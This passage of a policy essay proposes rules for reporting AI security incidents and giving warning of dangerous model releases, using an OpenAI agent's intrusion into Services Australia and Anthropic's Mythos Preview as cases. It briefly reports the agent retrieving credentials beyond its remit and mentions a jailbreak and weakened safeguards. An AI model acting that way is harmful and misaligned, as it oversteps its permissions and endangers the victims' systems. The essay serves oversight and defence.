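A developer should send what it knows within 24 hours, mark the rest as unknown and correct the report later, much as the EU's code of practice already allows. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a developer has already found the cause of an incident, because they lead to unreliable reports. But extra time didn't make OpenAI's report reliable. After at least 29 days, OpenAI wrote in an email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. It later stated, according to IT-Online, that the model had retrieved some.

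Even 24 hours is slow if the agent is still inside the system. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is an average given by a politician, and the time must vary widely between flaws. Still, an active intrusion warrants an immediate phone call, with the form to follow.

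Governments can report secret matters quickly when the law requires it. As Malik and colleagues point out, the US defence secretary must notify Congress in writing of certain sensitive military operations within 48 hours. For offensive cyber operations, the law requires only a quarterly briefing.

Companies would need to give notice of a new model at least a set number of days before releasing it. Many organisations install updates monthly, so 30 days would give them one full round of patching. A shorter period would be easier for companies to accept, but some operators would get the warning after their last chance to update before the release.

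### Who should send it, and to whom?

A developer can warn the victim directly or tell its own government, which then passes the message on. The direct route is faster, but the recipient may not take the message seriously. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the inbox OpenAI used was prone to hoaxes. A message from a US agency over a line that both governments test regularly would have been harder to overlook, but the agency might have taken a week to agree on the wording. The safest scheme would require both messages at the same time, so that neither has to wait for the other.

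Each government should name one office that answers at any hour and decide in advance whom that office will call. Services Australia had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after a minister's representative texted to ask whether anyone had told it. Two of the four affected systems belonged to state bodies, so a federal contact would have needed their contact details too.

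The chosen office also needs the legal right to read the notifications it receives. Malik and colleagues compared six national parliamentary oversight arrangements and concluded that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully be notified of a specific ongoing operation. In several of the other countries, the law that gives overseers access to secret information excludes ongoing operations. An AI institute could have a similar problem if its staff lacked the clearance to read a foreign agency's report, and it would be better to find this out before an emergency.

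### How long should it stay secret, and what may the recipient do?

While a security hole is open, both the AI company and the affected organisation may want to keep the incident quiet. The Services Australia security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, and OpenAI has a "Slow Track" for publishing incidents that affect other organisations. A scheme should set separate deadlines for telling the victim and for publishing, because an open hole is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim.

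Canadian law has a good model for longer secrecy. Malik and colleagues explain that a minister can stop a parliamentary committee from examining an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and that the restriction ends when the operation does. A government that delayed a notice to protect a police investigation could likewise be required to give reasons and to send the notice once the investigation ended.

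Recipients should be free to pass protective advice to hospitals, banks and other operators without asking the sender each time. They might also want to fine the developer, ban the model, share the notice with a third country or give it to their own hackers. The more of these other uses a scheme allows, the less senders will disclose. Governments could copy the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses, but it would be very hard to enforce because outsiders can't see who in an intelligence agency has read a notice. Leaving out anything a hacker could use therefore protects against misuse better than recipients' promises to follow the list.

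Penalties are harder to rule out, since a country whose computers have been broken into will want to investigate. Australia is planning a compromise in which companies that report on time get some protection from penalties.

### What should silence cost?

Waiting badly embarrassed OpenAI, which apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), but it had almost no legal effect. Australian police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and according to HeadTopics, the company isn't expected to face consequences.

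The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered. It plans a new AI safety regulator and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing harm. It is also considering six duties for AI companies, including prompt notification, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government hasn't yet said how quickly companies would have to report.

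RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and found more frequent security gaps where a regime's basic parts, including enforcement, were weak. The penalties it describes for AI developers rise in steps from a plan to correct the problem to a suspension of operations. For incident reports, the heaviest penalty should be for reporting late, because companies will be tempted to hide an accident if the penalty for the accident itself is heavier than the penalty for hiding it.

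States can't fine each other for failing to send notices, and withholding notices from a government that never sends any would mostly hurt that country's hospitals and banks. Requiring a short report every month, even when there is nothing to disclose, would do less harm. An official who isn't sure what the country's developers are doing would then have to ask them before signing, and a false "nothing to report" could embarrass the government later.

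### How the published proposals compare

Belfield proposes a scheme with a much stronger penalty. Companies would tell their own government about large training runs. An International AI Agency, which could grow out of the network of AI institutes, would harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries followed them, eventually by inspecting data centres. Countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced chips. That would seriously hurt a country that buys its chips abroad but have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

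The plan also includes a way to catch some unreported training. Auditors would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't return a solution in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditors wouldn't learn what the chip was computing, so they couldn't tell whether the model was capable of hacking.

Belfield's other institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train the most advanced models together at secure sites. The partners would have little need to notify each other about models they built together. Everyone else would still need to give notice, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Belfield estimates that building these institutions could take years or decades, so governments need something simpler for the models coming out next year.

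| Proposal | Trigger | What the recipient gets | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Planned training run above a computing threshold | The company's plans, later a risk assessment | Nothing at first, later approve or refuse |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a computing threshold | Audits of the model, its security and the company's management | Pause development |
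| Malik and colleagues | Authorisation of an autonomous cyber weapon | Within 72 hours, confirmation of a review and a description of likely effects | Question the reviewers and publish a finding |
| Frontier Model Forum | A precisely defined incident | A report after enough time for analysis | Oversee safety across the industry |
| Australian review | An AI-related breach or other harm | A report by a deadline not yet set | Penalise late or missing reports |

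The notice Malik and colleagues propose is the easiest to adopt, because a country can do it alone. It would need changes to surveillance and oversight laws, but no treaty. But it covers only a state's own weapons, so nobody would have learned about Mythos Preview from it alone.

### A notice for Mythos Preview

The form below uses facts that are now public to illustrate a hypothetical US warning to allies a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

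| Field | Entry | Could a government have filled it in before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, with Anthropic's help |
| Launch date | 7 April 2026 | Yes, with Anthropic's help |
| Users | 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 other organisations | Partly, because the list might still have been changing |
| Weights | Not published | Yes, with Anthropic's help |
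| Developer's findings | Finds zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and builds complete attacks | Yes, once Anthropic had tested it |
| Independent test | Three complete attacks on a simulated network in ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each | Only if an institute had received the model early enough |
| Flaws awaiting a patch | Thousands | A rough number, with the details going only to software makers |
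| When rivals may catch up | Within 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic estimated in June | Only as a guess |
| Advice to operators | Install updates faster and fix basic weaknesses | Yes, without any help |

The government could have completed only the last line of the form without Anthropic. The form would also have needed updates, because a newer version of the model did better in AISI's test and Australia gained access in June, as Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026) notes.

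The advice hardly depends on the rest of the form. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should follow existing security guidance, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Agencies should be doing this anyway, so the most useful thing a notice would give them is the model's release date. A hospital that knows a strong model is coming in April can bring forward a big update planned for June and make sure its few security staff aren't all on holiday.

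### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that some users weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for ordinary work. If defenders are notified only after the release, attackers may already have the model.

The warning time defenders need depends on whether a patch exists. If it does, operators have to install it, and a few weeks' notice would help many of them. If nobody knows about the flaw yet, someone has to find it, report it and wait for the software maker to fix it. Anthropic allows 90 days plus 45 for that before it publishes the flaw. In the four days between the joint report on Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights, an operator could have installed some overdue updates, but software makers couldn't have found and fixed many new flaws.

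Developers could give defenders more time by releasing a model in stages. They would offer it as a hosted service first, give defenders a version with fewer safeguards, and publish the weights after a fixed period. Moonshot came close to this with Kimi K3, which was available for about 11 days before the planned release of its weights. A three-month wait would cover the main part of a normal disclosure period.

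Holding a model back for three months is a lot to ask of a company like Moonshot. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones, so the model could be out of date soon after its release. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make openness depend on credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Their approach could prevent a dangerous release, which a notice can't do, but someone would need to judge the evidence and have the authority to block the release.

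Governments can also get an early warning from closed models, without the open-weight developer's help. If the usual gap between closed and open-weight models had held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the gap may not hold for a jump in capability like Mythos Preview's. Even so, officials could have included a rough range like this in an April notice and used the summer to patch.

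No notice will cover what users do with the weights afterwards. Someone could train a published model to write better exploits and tell nobody, so institutes would need to keep testing popular modified versions.

### Target lists, small developers and vetoes

Hackers would have reason to steal a collection of notices. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans from American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data but warned the companies that the hackers might have seen it. A notification scheme can reduce this danger by keeping unpatched flaws out of its notices and sending the details of an incident only to the country affected. Some risk remains, because attackers could use even a list of recently hacked agencies to find poor security. Offices should delete the details once the victim has fixed the problem.

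Small companies may struggle with the extra work. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules can keep small firms out of the market, and they recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. A one-page notice is a small burden. Testing costs more, but ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack would have cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6, and a government institute could pay for them. The main expense for a start-up would be searching the logs of every agent. A start-up might deserve free tools or more time for its final report, but it shouldn't be exempt from reporting a break-in, because the hole in Services Australia's server would have been the same if a ten-person company's agent had found it.

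The fear that notices will turn into a veto is well founded. Belfield describes how advance notice of a training run could become a required risk assessment and then official approval. Scholefield and colleagues want AI institutes to be able to pause development. Drafters can rule out a formal veto by stating that the developer may release the model on the planned date whether or not anyone replies, just as a country can launch a missile after giving notice.

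A notification scheme's rules can't stop a government from using what it learns under its other laws. In June, US officials used export controls against Anthropic after a company told them about a jailbreak of Fable 5. A foreign government that received a worrying notice could ban the model at home or lobby the US government to delay its release. Some people would welcome that if the model was dangerous, but companies will disclose less under a voluntary scheme if they think each notice is an application for permission. Governments that want the power to stop a release should therefore set it out in a separate law.
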